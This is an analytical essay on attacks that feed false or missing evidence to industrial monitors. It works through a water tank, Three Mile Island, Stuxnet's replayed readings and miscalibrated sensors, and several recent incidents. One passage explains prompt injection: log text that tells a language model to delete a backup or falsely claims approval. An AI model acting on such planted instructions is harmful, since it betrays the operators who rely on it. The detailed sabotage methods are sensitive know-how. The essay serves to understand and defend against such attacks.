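# Trust-based attacks on automated systems: false sensor readings, false logs and how far a monitor should trust them

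## How a monitoring system turns readings into beliefs

Trust-based attacks falsify the evidence on which automated systems act. In a waterworks or a power station, that evidence includes sensor readings, messages between computers and log entries. An attacker who can alter it does not need to change the software that interprets it. The software still works as designed, but false inputs cause it to do harm or to report that all is well while the plant is breaking. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a manual from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on the computers that measure and drive physical equipment, lists false information sent to operators as a possible incident. The false information may hide a change to the plant or provoke the operators into a harmful action. The best-known case of hiding is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in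 2010, which damaged machines in Iran's nuclear programme while the operators' screens showed normal readings.

A monitor is any person, program or model that judges the state of a system from readings and records. Trust-based attacks work because the monitor has no other access to the system. Each reading arrives through a channel, which is the whole path from the physical quantity to the stored value.

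One example is a water tank with straight sides and a floor of 10 square metres. The water normally stands at 1.5 m and spills over the rim at 2.7 m. A gauge measures the level, one meter measures the flow in and another measures the flow out. Normally 20 litres a second flow in and 20 flow out, so the level stays constant. If the outflow drops to 15, the surplus of 5 litres a second, or 18 cubic metres an hour, raises the level by 1.8 m an hour, or 3 cm a minute. The water then rises the 1.2 m to the rim in 40 minutes and the tank overflows.

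### From the water to the screen

Suppose the level gauge is a pressure sensor on the tank floor. Water 1.5 m deep adds about 14.7 kilopascals to the air pressure. The gauge measures pressure rather than level, and converting pressure to depth means trusting that the liquid has the density of water and that no sludge has blocked the sensor's opening.

A transmitter then turns the pressure into an electric current, commonly between 4 and 20 milliamperes. If the engineers let 4 stand for an empty tank and 20 for 3 m of water, a level of 1.5 m gives 12 milliamperes. Treating the current as a water level means trusting that it came from the transmitter, since 12 milliamperes from any other source would look the same at the far end of the wire.

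The wire ends at a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives actuators such as valves, pumps and motors. The controller measures the current and converts it to metres with a factor stored in its memory. If a technician once entered a range of 2 m instead of 3 m, the controller converts the same 12 milliamperes to 1.0 m, which is wrong even though every component is working. The controller may also act on the number immediately. In the control loop that NIST describes, the controller compares measurements with a target value, the set point, and sends commands to the actuators. Such loops repeat at intervals of milliseconds to minutes, so a plant often acts on a reading before anyone has looked at it.

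Next the number travels to a control centre. In a small plant, it goes by cable. Where sites are far apart, as along a pipeline, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects the readings by telephone line, radio or satellite. Telemetry means the measurements and event records that a system sends out about itself. The control centre treats the number as current and as coming unaltered from this tank's controller. Many older industrial protocols give the receiver no way to check any of this.

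A server at the control centre stores the value, and a database called the historian keeps it with a time stamp. A log is a record like this, with events or values listed in order of time. It is only as reliable as the clock that stamped it and the people and programs allowed to write to it. An engineer who wants to know next week what the tank did tonight will read the log, because tonight's water level can no longer be measured.

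The operator display, or human-machine interface (HMI), then draws a blue column a little over half full. The column may show a value one second old, or the last value that arrived before the radio link dropped. The operator cannot tell which unless the designers made the two look different.

The last step is an alarm or an automatic action. The software stores a range of acceptable values and a response to readings outside it. If the tank's alarm threshold is 2.4 m, a surplus of 5 litres a second brings the level there after 30 minutes, which leaves the operator 10 minutes to respond. But the threshold is also a stored number, and NIST lists unauthorized changes to alarm thresholds among incidents that could damage equipment or endanger lives. Anyone who raises the threshold to 2.8 m disables the alarm without falsifying any readings.

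In some plants, sensor values go to a station where a person studies them and decides what to do, with no automatic link between sensor and actuator. This protects against a misbehaving controller but much less against false readings, because the person sees the same numbers the controller would have received.

### What the tank's instruments support

A monitor cannot determine the tank's condition from any one of the three instruments alone. The table shows what it could reasonably conclude from each, assuming the reading is true.

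| Evidence | Conclusion | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Level gauge: 1.50 m | The tank is at its normal level | Whether it is filling or draining |
| Level gauge: 1.50 m, then 1.53 m a minute later | The level is rising 1.8 m an hour and will reach the rim in about 39 minutes | The reason |
| Inflow meter: 20 litres a second | Water is arriving at the usual rate | The level, and how much is leaving |
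| Both flow meters: 20 in, 15 out | The level ought to be rising 1.8 m an hour | The present level, and any leak |
| All three instruments | The level, its trend and a cross-check | Which instrument is wrong, if they disagree |

A monitor that combines its readings produces a state estimate, which is its best calculation of the system's true condition. If the tank's level starts at 1.5 m and the meters report a surplus that should raise it by 0.3 m in ten minutes, the monitor's model predicts a level of 1.8 m. If the gauge still shows 1.5 m, the difference between the reading and the prediction, called the residual, is 0.3 m. Real instruments are never exact, so small residuals are expected, and designers choose a threshold above which the monitor raises an alarm.

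A residual of 0.3 m is too large to ignore in this tank, but it could have several causes. The gauge may have stuck, one of the flow meters may be wrong, or all three instruments may be right and 5 litres a second are escaping through a crack near the floor. Each belief leads to a different action. An operator who trusts a stuck gauge does nothing, and the tank overflows half an hour later. An operator who decides that the gauge has stuck and shuts the inlet is right to do so unless the tank is cracked. In that case, 20 litres a second are leaving with none arriving, and the tank is empty in twelve and a half minutes.

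### The relief-valve light at Three Mile Island

Even a correct reading can mislead, because it is evidence of something closer to the instrument than the condition the operator wants to know about.

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the second reactor of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to lower the pressure in the reactor's cooling system, then stuck open. The valve's indicator light in the control room showed the command sent to the valve, not the valve's actual position. When the control system sent the command to close, the panel therefore showed a closed valve. Cooling water kept escaping, and part of the reactor core melted. The Electric Power Research Institute, the US electricity industry's research body, counted the operators' ignorance of the open valve as a contributing factor in the accident and observed that the instruments for watching the valve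 did not clearly indicate its position.

The light correctly showed the command, and nothing between the control system and the light had failed. The designers had built the panel on the inference that a valve commanded to close has closed, and that inference was wrong here. It holds on nearly every day of a plant's life, but it fails when the valve stays open despite the command, which is when an operator most needs a position indicator.

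After the accident, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drew up an action plan. According to the NRC's *Task II.D*, one item required all operating licence holders and applicants to display relief and safety valve positions in the control room. The requirement has its own paragraph in the federal regulations, which the NRC's *References and Guidance* lists as "Direct Indication of Relief and Safety Valve Position".

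"Direct" turns out to be a matter of degree. The owner of Beaver Valley, another nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, set out its own instruments in a licence filing to the NRC (1995). The rule, as the filing restates it, accepts either a reliable direct indication of position or a reliable indication of flow downstream of the valve. The plant's first reactor had several instruments for its relief valves, at different distances from the fact:

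- A switch on the valve's stem shows whether the stem has moved. It takes on trust that the part which seals the opening moves with the stem.
- Acoustic detectors downstream pick up the noise of flow. EPRI, which evaluated detectors of this type, describes them as similar to microphones and reports that steam passing through a valve is far louder than the background when the valve is tightly shut.
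- A temperature sensor sits on the discharge pipe. The relief valves share that pipe, so a hot pipe does not single out the open valve, and the metal will stay hot for a while after the flow has stopped.
- Further along, a tank collects the discharge, and its level, pressure and temperature rise when something upstream is open or leaking.

The filing classes both the switch and the acoustic detectors as direct position indicators, although the acoustic detectors detect the sound of flow rather than measure position. This probably doesn't make them less useful. The operators at Three Mile Island needed to know whether the reactor was losing coolant, and the noise of escaping steam is better evidence of that than the valve's position. Which instrument is better depends on what the operators need to know, and a panel label that reads only "closed" doesn't show them what the instrument can be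 used to determine.

According to the same filing, the position indicators trigger no automatic functions. They exist to help operators diagnose what is happening. A false indication can therefore do damage only by misleading someone, as it did in 1979.

### Faults and adversaries

The stuck valve at Three Mile Island was an accidental fault. The timing and value of a wrong reading caused by a fault don't depend on what would do the most damage, whereas an adversary chooses both with damage in mind.

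If the tank's level gauge freezes at 1.5 m on a quiet night, when the true level is also 1.5 m, the fault does no harm and a technician finds it at the next calibration. If an adversary holds the reading at 1.5 m during the 40 minutes in which the tank is filling, the reading stays the same while the true level rises. An accidental freeze is unlikely to happen during filling in any given week, but an adversary can choose that time.

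Much fault detection relies on faults being accidental. For example, the current from the tank's gauge starts at 4 milliamperes instead of zero so that the controller can tell a broken wire, which carries no current, from an empty tank. This works well for broken wires, but it offers no protection against a person who feeds 12 milliamperes into the wire.

Redundancy relies on sensors failing independently. If a tank has three level gauges, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on a given day, and they fail independently, the chance that two or more fail on the same day is about three in a million. A monitor that goes with the majority will then hardly ever be wrong. But an attacker who has gained access to the controller that all three gauges feed can alter three readings with little more effort than one. NIST notes that SCADA systems usually have considerable redundancy, but that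 this "may not be a sufficient countermeasure in the face of a malicious attack". NIST's example SCADA layout includes a backup control centre in case the main one malfunctions, but if the backup draws on the same field sites, it will receive the same false readings.

Operating rules can also assume that sensors fail at random. At Beaver Valley's first reactor, three channels measured the water level in the vessel that regulates the reactor's pressure, and the specifications that the owner filed with the NRC required at least two to work. Operators had seven days to restore a single failed channel, or 48 hours if only one channel still worked, before they had to begin shutting the reactor down. These allowances make sense if the remaining channels fail at random, because another failure within the week is improbable, but they make less sense if an attacker is waiting for a channel to go out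 of service.

The owner filed to relax the rules for valve indicators, arguing that one qualified indicator per valve was sufficient and that requiring a working spare could force a needless shutdown whenever the spare broke. A qualified indicator was one that had met the requirements for earthquakes and for harsh conditions inside the plant. Under the relaxed rules, the owner could remove the acoustic detectors on the relief valves or leave them in place unused. The argument is good against those hazards, and needless shutdowns are worth avoiding. But a second indicator that works on a different principle would also expose a falsified first one. The owner did not consider that benefit, and the regulator's criteria gave the owner no reason to.

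Designers had reason to plan for faults rather than attacks. According to NIST, industrial control systems at first had little in common with office computing because they were isolated, used proprietary protocols and ran on specialized hardware. To falsify a reading, a person generally had to get into the site with the right tools, and anyone who could do that could do damage in simpler ways. Faults happened every week, so engineers could count them, test for them and predict their rate. Attacks provide no such statistics, and an attacker who studies the safeguards will avoid whatever caught the last attempt.

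Control systems gradually lost this isolation. Plant owners wanted production figures in the head office and engineers wanted to make repairs remotely, so control systems began to use ordinary computers, operating systems and network protocols. Wireless links also let people access the equipment just by being near it. Industrial equipment lasts a long time, so a gauge designed with only corrosion and broken wires in mind may now send its readings over a network that strangers can reach.

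## Falsifying the evidence compared with changing the code

An attacker who wants the water tank to overflow could rewrite the controller's program to keep the inlet open at any level, or leave the program alone and hold the gauge reading at 1.5 m. Either attack makes the tank overflow, but after the second, an engineer who compares the program line by line with the approved copy finds no difference.

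In a trust-based attack, an adversary does harm through false or missing evidence while the system's decision procedure runs as its designers intended. The decision procedure is whatever turns evidence into action, such as a program, a rule in an operating manual or a person's judgement. An attack belongs to this class if the system would have acted properly had its inputs been true. Falsely reporting 1.5 m so that the controller keeps the inlet open qualifies, because the inlet should stay open at a real 1.5 m. Rewriting the controller does not qualify, because the rewritten controller would keep the inlet open even with a correct reading of 2.6 m.

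Some changes fail the test without touching any code. Raising the tank's alarm threshold, for example, stops the alarm from sounding at a true reading that should set it off, so this case belongs with altered code.

### True at the sensor, false of the room

Someone holds a candle under a thermostat in a cold room. The air at the sensor reaches 25°C, the sensor reports this correctly, and the thermostat turns the heating off while the rest of the room stays at 12°C. Nobody has changed the wiring or the program.

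An input is best called true when what the system infers from it is true. The thermostat is meant to heat the whole room, and its designers used the air at the sensor as a stand-in for the air everywhere else. If the whole room had been at 25°C, turning the heating off would have been right, so the candle counts as a trust-based attack. If "inputs" meant only the temperature at the sensor, they would have been true, and the thermostat's error would be a design fault. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same gap between what it measured and what people inferred from it, though no adversary was involved.

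This interpretation has a drawback, because almost any bad design can be redescribed as a sound procedure with a false assumption about its inputs. An installer who mounts the thermostat above a radiator gets the same cold room without an attacker. The difference is that the adversary with the candle broke a connection the designers relied on, between the thermostat's reading and the room's temperature, which normally holds but never held above the radiator. Calling the candle an attack doesn't excuse the designers, since a second sensor across the room would have exposed it.

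### Whether a true price can be false evidence

The same problem came before a US court in a case involving Mango Markets, a trading and lending platform. It ran on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. Users could borrow against their holdings, which the platform valued using a price feed from outside exchanges. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself in October 2022 to inflate the price of MNGO, the platform's own token. He then used contracts tied to that price as collateral to borrow about $110 million from the platform's users.

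For example, suppose a lender advances half the market value of any collateral, and a trader owns a million tokens that last sold at 4 cents. The tokens are valued at $40,000, so the trader can borrow $20,000. If few tokens are on sale, the trader may be able to push the price to 40 cents by spending only $30,000 on more of them. The original million are then valued at $400,000, and the trader borrows $200,000 against them. When the buying stops and the price falls back to 4 cents, the lender holds $40,000 of collateral against a debt of $200,000. The trader can default and still be $130,000 ahead after writing off both the purchases and the original tokens.

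Every price in this example is accurate, because tokens did trade at 40 cents, but the lender wrongly infers that a million tokens are worth 40 cents each when they would sell for far less. The loan would have been sound if they had been worth that much. An accurate price can therefore be misleading evidence, as can an accurate temperature at the sensor.

A price feed can mislead the lender even if a token has no true value beyond what people pay for it. The lender needs to know whether it could sell the collateral for enough to cover the loan, and the price of a few small trades is weak evidence of that. The objection that a market price can't be wrong has some force when the price rises because many people want to buy, since no program can tell whether the buyers are being foolish.

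In 2024 a jury found Eisenberg guilty of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud. In 2025 the judge, Arun Subramanian, vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had tried those charges in the wrong district. He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud, finding no evidence that the platform required borrowers to promise repayment. He also reasoned that Eisenberg had made no false statement about his collateral, because the software itself calculated the collateral's "actual value".

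The prosecutors appealed in a brief filed on 22 December 2025. According to DL News, they argued that the word "borrow" implies an intent to repay and that the platform's user guide set out what borrowers owed. They also compared the algorithm to the software banks use to approve loans, and pointed out that people controlled the algorithm and could pause it, as they did in response to Eisenberg.

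The acquittal doesn't settle whether the price was false evidence, because wire fraud depends on what Eisenberg represented to someone else, while the security question is what the contract inferred from the feed. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025), a law firm's reading of the ruling, also separates the two. It treats the alleged manipulation of MNGO on other platforms as a matter of its effect on the broader market, outside Mango Markets. The judge's phrase "actual value" is hard to accept as an engineering description, because the platform multiplied a recent price by a quantity that nobody could have sold at that price.

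### Corrupted results and the people who rely on them

With the candle and the token, the attacker changed no code. fast16, a sabotage program whose oldest parts appear to date from about 2005, changed code to mislead the people who relied on its output. The security company SentinelOne published the first public analysis of fast16 in April 2026. Reversemode's *inside fast16s physics sabotage engine* (2026) quotes SentinelOne's description of a component that picks out high-precision calculation software and alters its code in the computer's memory so that it produces wrong results.

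*Fast16*, a further technical analysis, reports that the program tampers only with full-scale simulations of blasts and detonations, and only once the simulated material passes a density that uranium can reach only inside an implosion weapon. The program carries tailored modifications for up to ten versions of the software it targets, which suggests that its makers followed the victims' updates for years. The victims' identity is less certain, but Reversemode considers it plausible that Iran was using well-known simulation packages such as LS-DYNA at the time.

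The simulation program fails the test, because an engineer who entered the correct materials and dimensions still got a wrong result, but the engineers pass, because their conclusions would have been reasonable had the result been true. So fast16 counts as altered code for the simulator and as false evidence for its users, and it could do harm only through the users' decisions.

The narrow conditions also preserved the engineers' trust in the program. Checking the software against a small textbook problem would presumably have given the right answer. Repeating the full simulation on a neighbouring machine might not have helped either, because *Fast16* describes malware built to spread only within the victim's network.

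### Evidence that never arrives

An adversary can mislead a system without sending it false readings if the system treats silence as a sign that nothing has changed. In *ICS-Sniper*, Mitra, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied plants whose supervisory software runs in a distant data centre and exchanges messages with on-site controllers over an encrypted internet connection. The adversary controls a router at an internet provider on the route. Encryption prevents the adversary from reading, altering or forging the messages, but it can still see their size, direction and timing, and can drop them.

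A system of two connected tanks shows how a controller can cause damage even when every message it receives is authentic. One controller runs a pump that fills the second tank, and another closes that tank's inlet valve when the tank is full. The pump must then stop, but its controller learns about the valve only through the supervisory software. If the messages stop arriving, the controller keeps using the last value it received, "open", and runs the pump against a closed valve, which could burst the pipe.

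The adversary chooses which messages to drop by watching traffic patterns. Controllers report on a fixed schedule, so their encrypted messages form a repeating pattern that changes when part of the plant changes state. The adversary records a full working cycle, then blocks messages around the time of such a change in a later cycle. The adversary's first choice of moment mattered to the plant in 71% of cases, and the second choice did in the rest.

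Mitra and colleagues tried this on two emulations of a miniature six-stage water treatment plant in Singapore. One simulated the controllers in software and the other used real controllers, but both used a mathematical model of the water.

| Emulated plant | Messages blocked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated controllers, start of the cycle | 14 minutes | Clean water started about 15 minutes late |
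| Simulated controllers, late in the cycle | 14 minutes | A valve stayed open 9 minutes 11 seconds too long |
| Real controllers, start of the cycle | 1 minute | Clean water started 2 minutes late |

In each case the adversary dropped less than 5% of the packets that the plant exchanged with the supervisory software over the whole cycle.

The open valve fits the definition well. It should have closed when a pump elsewhere in the plant stopped, but its controller acted as if the pump were still running, in which case leaving the valve open would have been right. The late starts fit less well because some of the blocked messages were commands to begin work. Equipment waiting for a command isn't acting on false information, so blocking those commands was an ordinary, well-timed denial-of-service attack.

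The test covers the valve only if a reading has to be current to count as true. A controller that treats values older than a set limit as unknown would stop the pump instead of bursting the pipe, and the plant would lose only production time. But the limit can't be shorter than the normal gap between messages, which was a minute or more in the emulation with simulated controllers.

The detection results in *ICS-Sniper* are more mixed than its summary's claim that the attacks evade state-of-the-art detectors. Mitra and colleagues ran eight detectors in five scenarios. The detectors that watched network traffic raised no alert until each attack was over, because they check only when a message arrives. In two scenarios, none of the eight detectors raised an alert during the attack. But in two of the scenarios with real controllers, a detector that checked whether sensor and valve values were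 consistent raised an alert 0.4 seconds after the blocking began and sustained it for almost the whole minute. The researchers still count these cases as failures, because operators also need a network alert to locate the problem. That is a demanding standard, and many operators would welcome the first alert alone.

The attack also relies on idle periods between batches, and the researchers say it may not work on plants that run continuously. The losses they measured were minutes of production and some treated water, and no pipe burst even in simulation.

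### Poisoned data, adversarial examples and prompt injection

Attacks on machine-learning systems also work through data, and they overlap with trust-based attacks to different degrees.

Poisoning means tampering with the data from which a model learns. Suppose a water company trains a program on old records to recognize trouble, and an attacker adds records of overflows labelled as ordinary nights. The finished program will then ignore a real overflow even when the gauge is right. It therefore fails the test, and the attacker has changed its procedure just as editing the code would. But the training software ran as designed and would have produced a good rule if the records had been true, so for that software poisoning is a trust-based attack. The detectors in the *ICS-Sniper* experiments learned what was normal from two working cycles, and they could have learned to treat an attack under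 way during those cycles as normal.

An adversarial example is an input made to exploit a model's mistakes. In the usual illustration, someone puts a few stickers on a stop sign, and a car's image classifier takes it for a speed-limit sign. The camera's picture is accurate and any human driver would still see a stop sign, so the fault is in the classifier. If someone instead replaces the stop sign with a real speed-limit sign, the evidence itself is false and misleads both the classifier and the human driver. The stickers become a trust-based attack only when the classifier passes "speed limit" to a braking program whose own rules are sound.

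Prompt injection is text placed in data that a language model reads, which the model treats as an instruction. A log entry that falsely records a successful backup is false evidence. An entry that tells the model to delete the backup is neither true nor false, so the test does not apply, and the model fails by following an instruction in its data. Some text combines the two, such as a false statement that "The administrator has approved the deletion", which a model may also act on as permission. This is one reason logs are risky input for a language model that can act.

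### View and control

Industrial security has its own vocabulary for some of these differences. MITRE, a US non-profit research organization, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, with a separate part for industrial control systems. Three of its entries describe effects on a plant that are easy to confuse:

- Manipulation of view means that the adversary alters the information reported to operators or controllers. The tank's display shows 1.5 m while the water stands at 2.5 m.
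- Loss of view means that reporting stops for a long time or for good, and somebody has to go to the equipment and deal with it by hand. MITRE lists a temporary interruption separately, as denial of view.
- Manipulation of control means that the adversary changes set points or other parameters, or sends commands to the equipment. The adversary shuts the tank's outlet valve.

MITRE sorts attacks by their effect, but a trust-based attack is defined by how it causes harm, so MITRE's categories don't match the definition exactly. The closest is manipulation of view. Loss of view may deceive nobody, since an operator with a blank screen knows to send someone to check the tank. But if the display keeps showing the last value it received, the operator believes the level is steady, and the outage has the same effect as a false reading.

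A false level reading can make a working controller open the inlet, so the attacker floods the site without issuing a command. An attacker who instead shuts the outlet valve and leaves the readings alone manipulates control without deceiving anyone. With the usual inflow of 20 litres a second and no outflow, the tank would overflow in 10 minutes, but the operator would see the level rising from the start.

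### Which component, and which monitor

One objection is that the distinction between falsifying evidence and changing code is artificial. Attackers rarely falsify readings by physical means, such as holding a candle to a temperature sensor. False readings usually come from code running in, for example, a transmitter, a controller or a computer that relays messages. If the attacker had to change code anyway, it seems pointless to put the attack in a separate class.

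Whether an attack falsifies the evidence or changes the code depends on which component the attacker has compromised and which monitor is being considered. Suppose the attacker stores the wrong range in the tank's controller, so that it reports a true level of 1.5 m as 1.0 m. The controller no longer works as designed, but the operator display and the historian still do, and both receive false evidence. A technician who suspects the display can inspect its software and find nothing wrong, or reinstall it and see the same 1.0 m, and so has to trace the reading back along the channel towards the tank.

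Many attacks are trust-based relative to someone, but not all are. An attacker who shuts the outlet valve and leaves the readings alone has misled no monitor. Stuxnet changed code in controllers and also misled the people watching the machines, so it belongs in both categories.

"Trust-based" therefore describes an attack on a particular monitor, not on a plant as a whole. Claims of protection are also specific to a kind of attack on a particular device. A controller that runs only approved software is protected against an attacker rewriting its program, but it will still run that program on whatever current arrives on the wire from the gauge.

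## What attackers did to readings and displays in industrial plants

Stuxnet contained two separate attacks, and only one of them replayed recorded readings. Most retellings combine the two, saying that the worm spun Iran's centrifuges until they broke while operators' screens showed a recording of normal operation. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Ralph Langner, a control-system security specialist whose team analyzed the code in 2010, calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet.

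Both attacks targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where centrifuges spin uranium gas to separate its lighter atoms from its heavier ones. Iran ran the centrifuges in groups of 164, called cascades, each divided into 15 stages. One attack strained the centrifuges' fragile rotors by raising the gas pressure, and the other by changing the rotors' speed.

### The overpressure attack

Iran's centrifuges broke so often that the plant had a protection system to keep a cascade running when some of them failed. When a centrifuge began to vibrate, valves cut it off from its neighbours, and its green dot on the control room's screen turned grey. If too many centrifuges dropped out of one stage, the pressure there rose and an exhaust valve opened to let gas out. Grey dots were so common that they appear in official press photographs of a presidential visit in 2008. This helped the attackers,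 because another breakage gave operators little reason to suspect sabotage.

The attack code ran on the controllers of this protection system, between the plant's own control program and the sensors and valves. It usually passed every signal through unchanged. When the process reached a particular combination of conditions, the code recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and fed them to the control program in a loop. The program kept working as designed, but on false readings, and its commands no longer reached the valves. The looped values also went to the operators' screens and any software alarms.

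Meanwhile the attack code closed the valves on the first two and last two stages of each cascade. Gas kept flowing in and could not get out, so the pressure rose.

The loop alone could not have kept the exhaust valves closed, because small dedicated pressure controllers, one for each stage, operated them. These controllers received the sensor signals directly and would have released the gas. Langner concludes, "with some uncertainty left", that the attackers falsified the calibration of the pressure sensors. A sensor's raw signal does not match the pressure exactly, so the pressure controller stores a correction. Malicious code can overwrite this correction so that the controller converts any signal, however high, into a normal pressure. The attackers had to do the same for the sensors where gas entered and left the cascade, because their readings would otherwise have closed the main feed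 valves and set off an alarm.

The code also monitored the centrifuges closely enough to stop before the gas solidified. Solidified gas would have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, and Iranian engineers would have found the cause fairly quickly. Langner infers that the attackers instead wanted rotors to wear out early, though not necessarily during an attack.

### The rotor-speed attack

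In 2009 the attackers introduced a simpler version aimed at the system that drives the rotors. The new code raised the rotors' speed from the normal 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. The stress in a rotor's wall grows with the square of its speed, so this raised the stress by about 80%. About a month later, the code slowed the rotors to 120 revolutions a minute and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes in all. On the way down and up, each rotor passed through speeds at which it vibrates and may break.

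This attack suspended the plant's control program for the length of each run instead of replaying old readings. The program normally read the speeds from the motors' power supplies and copied them into the controller's memory, where display software looks them up. With the program suspended, the memory kept the values from just before the attack, so any display that drew on it would have shown 63,000 throughout. Langner could not identify such a display in footage of the control rooms, but there may have been panels elsewhere in the plant.

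An old value was good enough because rotor speed normally stays constant. Pressure fluctuates, so someone might have noticed a reading that didn't change. A 21-second recording of pressure would presumably contain the usual small fluctuations.

The two attacks therefore deceived different monitors:

| Monitor | Overpressure attack | Rotor-speed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Main control program | Ran on looped readings | Did not run |
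| Pressure controllers for the exhaust valves | Probably ran on miscalibrated readings | Worked normally |
| Operator displays | Showed looped readings | Showed old speeds, if they showed speeds at all |

The speed attack left much true evidence in the plant. Langner points out that staff could have heard 164 rotors slow almost to a stop and start again if they had taken off their ear protection in the hall. An engineer who used the ordinary diagnostic tools during a run could have found the control program suspended. Because the attackers left the protection system alone, it would still have shut off each broken centrifuge and shown the loss, so the engineers would have known that rotors were breaking, but not why. To hear the rotors or find the suspended program, though, someone had to be listening or checking during the two runs, which took 65 minutes out of about two months, less than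 0.1% of the time.

Langner estimates that well over half of Stuxnet's development cost went into hiding the attack. This is an outsider's estimate, but the overpressure code makes it believable. Closing some valves is easy, and most of the ingenuity went into stopping a program, a set of pressure controllers and a roomful of people from reacting. He thinks the secrecy was worth the money because Iran had some 5,000 spare centrifuges, against about 4,000 in operation. Breaking all the working centrifuges at once would have delayed the programme by no more than the roughly two years he credits to Stuxnet, whereas unexplained breakages also made the engineers doubt their own competence.

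### Altered displays in the United States

In 2026 seven US agencies reported false displays at American sites. They published their joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, AA26-097A), on 7 April and updated it on 22 July. According to the agencies, a group affiliated with Iran had been disrupting controllers in water systems, energy companies and local government since at least March. The attackers connected to the controllers over the internet, using the manufacturers' own programming software.

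The agencies confirm several effects:

- The attackers copied project files, which hold a controller's program and settings, and then changed or deleted parts of the program.
- They altered data on operator displays.
- Their changes disabled critical shutdown and alarm logic, so that systems could enter unsafe conditions without any warning to operators.
- At one site, they loaded a project file that kept the instructions for running downstream equipment but overrode the ones that held the process within safe limits.
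- Some victims suffered interruptions and lost money.

The agencies give far less detail about the displays than about the controllers. They do not say what the screens showed, how long they showed it or whether any operator believed it. "Manipulation" could mean a plausible but wrong tank level or a reading that was obviously false. The agencies also do not say whether the false displays and the disabled alarms occurred at the same site. An operator facing only one of these would still have either working alarms or accurate displays, while both together would come close to what the overpressure attack did at Natanz.

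Other accounts fill these gaps without new evidence. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* says operators "saw numbers the attacker chose", which suggests a deception that the agencies do not claim. *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* (2026), by the security company Tenable, connects the altered displays with equipment running unsafely and without warning, but the agencies attribute the missing warnings to the disabled shutdown and alarm logic.

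Disabling an alarm changes the decision procedure, as raising the water tank's threshold did, but the silence can also mislead an operator. The project file that kept the downstream instructions probably had a similar effect, since people have no reason to inspect a controller while its equipment behaves as usual.

The July update expanded the list of manufacturers with affected equipment from one to three. Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs* (2026) reported in August that federal agencies were urging water utilities to take their Siemens controllers off the internet. The agencies warned that attacks could disrupt treatment and damage equipment.

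Attackers changed the readings from automatic tank gauges at American filling stations so that operators saw the wrong fuel levels, according to *A brief overview of the main incidents in industrial cybersecurity Q2 2026* (2026), which cites CNN. The report is by Kaspersky ICS CERT, the industrial-security team of the Russian company Kaspersky. The gauges measure the fuel in storage tanks, and some were online without a password. US officials suspected hackers linked to Iran but had little forensic evidence, and they reported no physical damage. In June, US agencies warned that intruders could also switch off alerts and alter the tank volumes stored in such gauges, which would make a gauge calculate the wrong quantity of fuel from a correct fuel level. Nobody has reported whether a station ordered too much fuel or missed a leak because of a false reading.

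### Operators who knew they had lost their view

Most attackers who reached control systems either deprived operators of readings or did not hide the damage. On 23 December 2015, intruders at three Ukrainian electricity distributors took over operators' workstations and opened circuit breakers, which left about 225,000 customers without power. The operators knew what was happening. At one company, an operator watched the cursor move across the screen while nobody in the room was touching the mouse. The intruders also wiped computers and disabled the devices that connected the control centres to the substations, so the companies had to send crews to close the breakers by hand.

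On 29 December 2025, attackers in Poland damaged control and communications equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms. Grid companies could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity.

Similar attacks hit American water utilities from late July 2026, with worse physical results. According to the FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), attackers changed the network addresses and passwords of controllers in at least seven states. The utilities could no longer monitor the equipment, and in some cases could not run it either. There was flooding, and some systems lost pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. The agencies did not say who was responsible. Press reports collected by Tenable put the number of affected states at 12 by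 early August.

The utilities responded as they did because they knew something was wrong. In Braham, a Minnesota town of about 1,700 people, the attack stopped the well and the treatment plant, and crews had the plant running again within about two hours. Plymouth, a larger city in the same state, disconnected its equipment at two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations so the attackers could not reach it, then ran it manually. Operators who trusted their screens would have had no reason to do that. Knowing about the attack still did not prevent all harm. A drop in pressure at a Georgia utility led to an advisory for 300,000 customers to boil their water, though the utility restored service within hours.

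One utility in the campaign found hidden changes when its staff noticed that controller programs at several sites did not match the expected versions. They reported altered project files to the FBI. It is unknown whether the changes affected any readings.

### Triton and the safety controller

Triton, malware found at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia in 2017, targeted the plant's safety controllers, which monitor the process independently of the operators and the main controllers. A safety controller reads its own sensors and shuts the process down when a value passes a dangerous limit, regardless of any other commands. The attackers tried to install their own code on these controllers. That August, an internal check on the controllers failed and they shut the plant down, as designed. The investigation into the shutdown uncovered the malware.

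This was an attack on code by the definition used so far. It could still have misled people, because a safety controller that no longer protects the plant may look the same from the control room as one that does. If the main controllers had then pushed the process past its limits, the shutdown people were relying on might not have happened. It is not publicly known whether the attackers intended this, or what they would have done next.

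The failure also supports Langner's concern about the overpressure attack. Its code was so complex that a small oversight, or a change in the plant's configuration, could have made it ineffective or crashed the controller and exposed the attack. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in its cascades, which would have made the attack useless.

### How often deception has worked

Documented cases in which operators believed false readings while their equipment was being damaged are very rare. Stuxnet is the best example, but the evidence comes from analysis of its code, which shows what the attackers built and what it would have done. The analysis includes no testimony from an operator who believed the pressure readings that the worm replayed in a loop. Nobody has published how many controllers at Natanz the worm infected, and Langner concedes that the centrifuge trouble visible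 in inspectors' reports from 2009 could in theory have had another cause.

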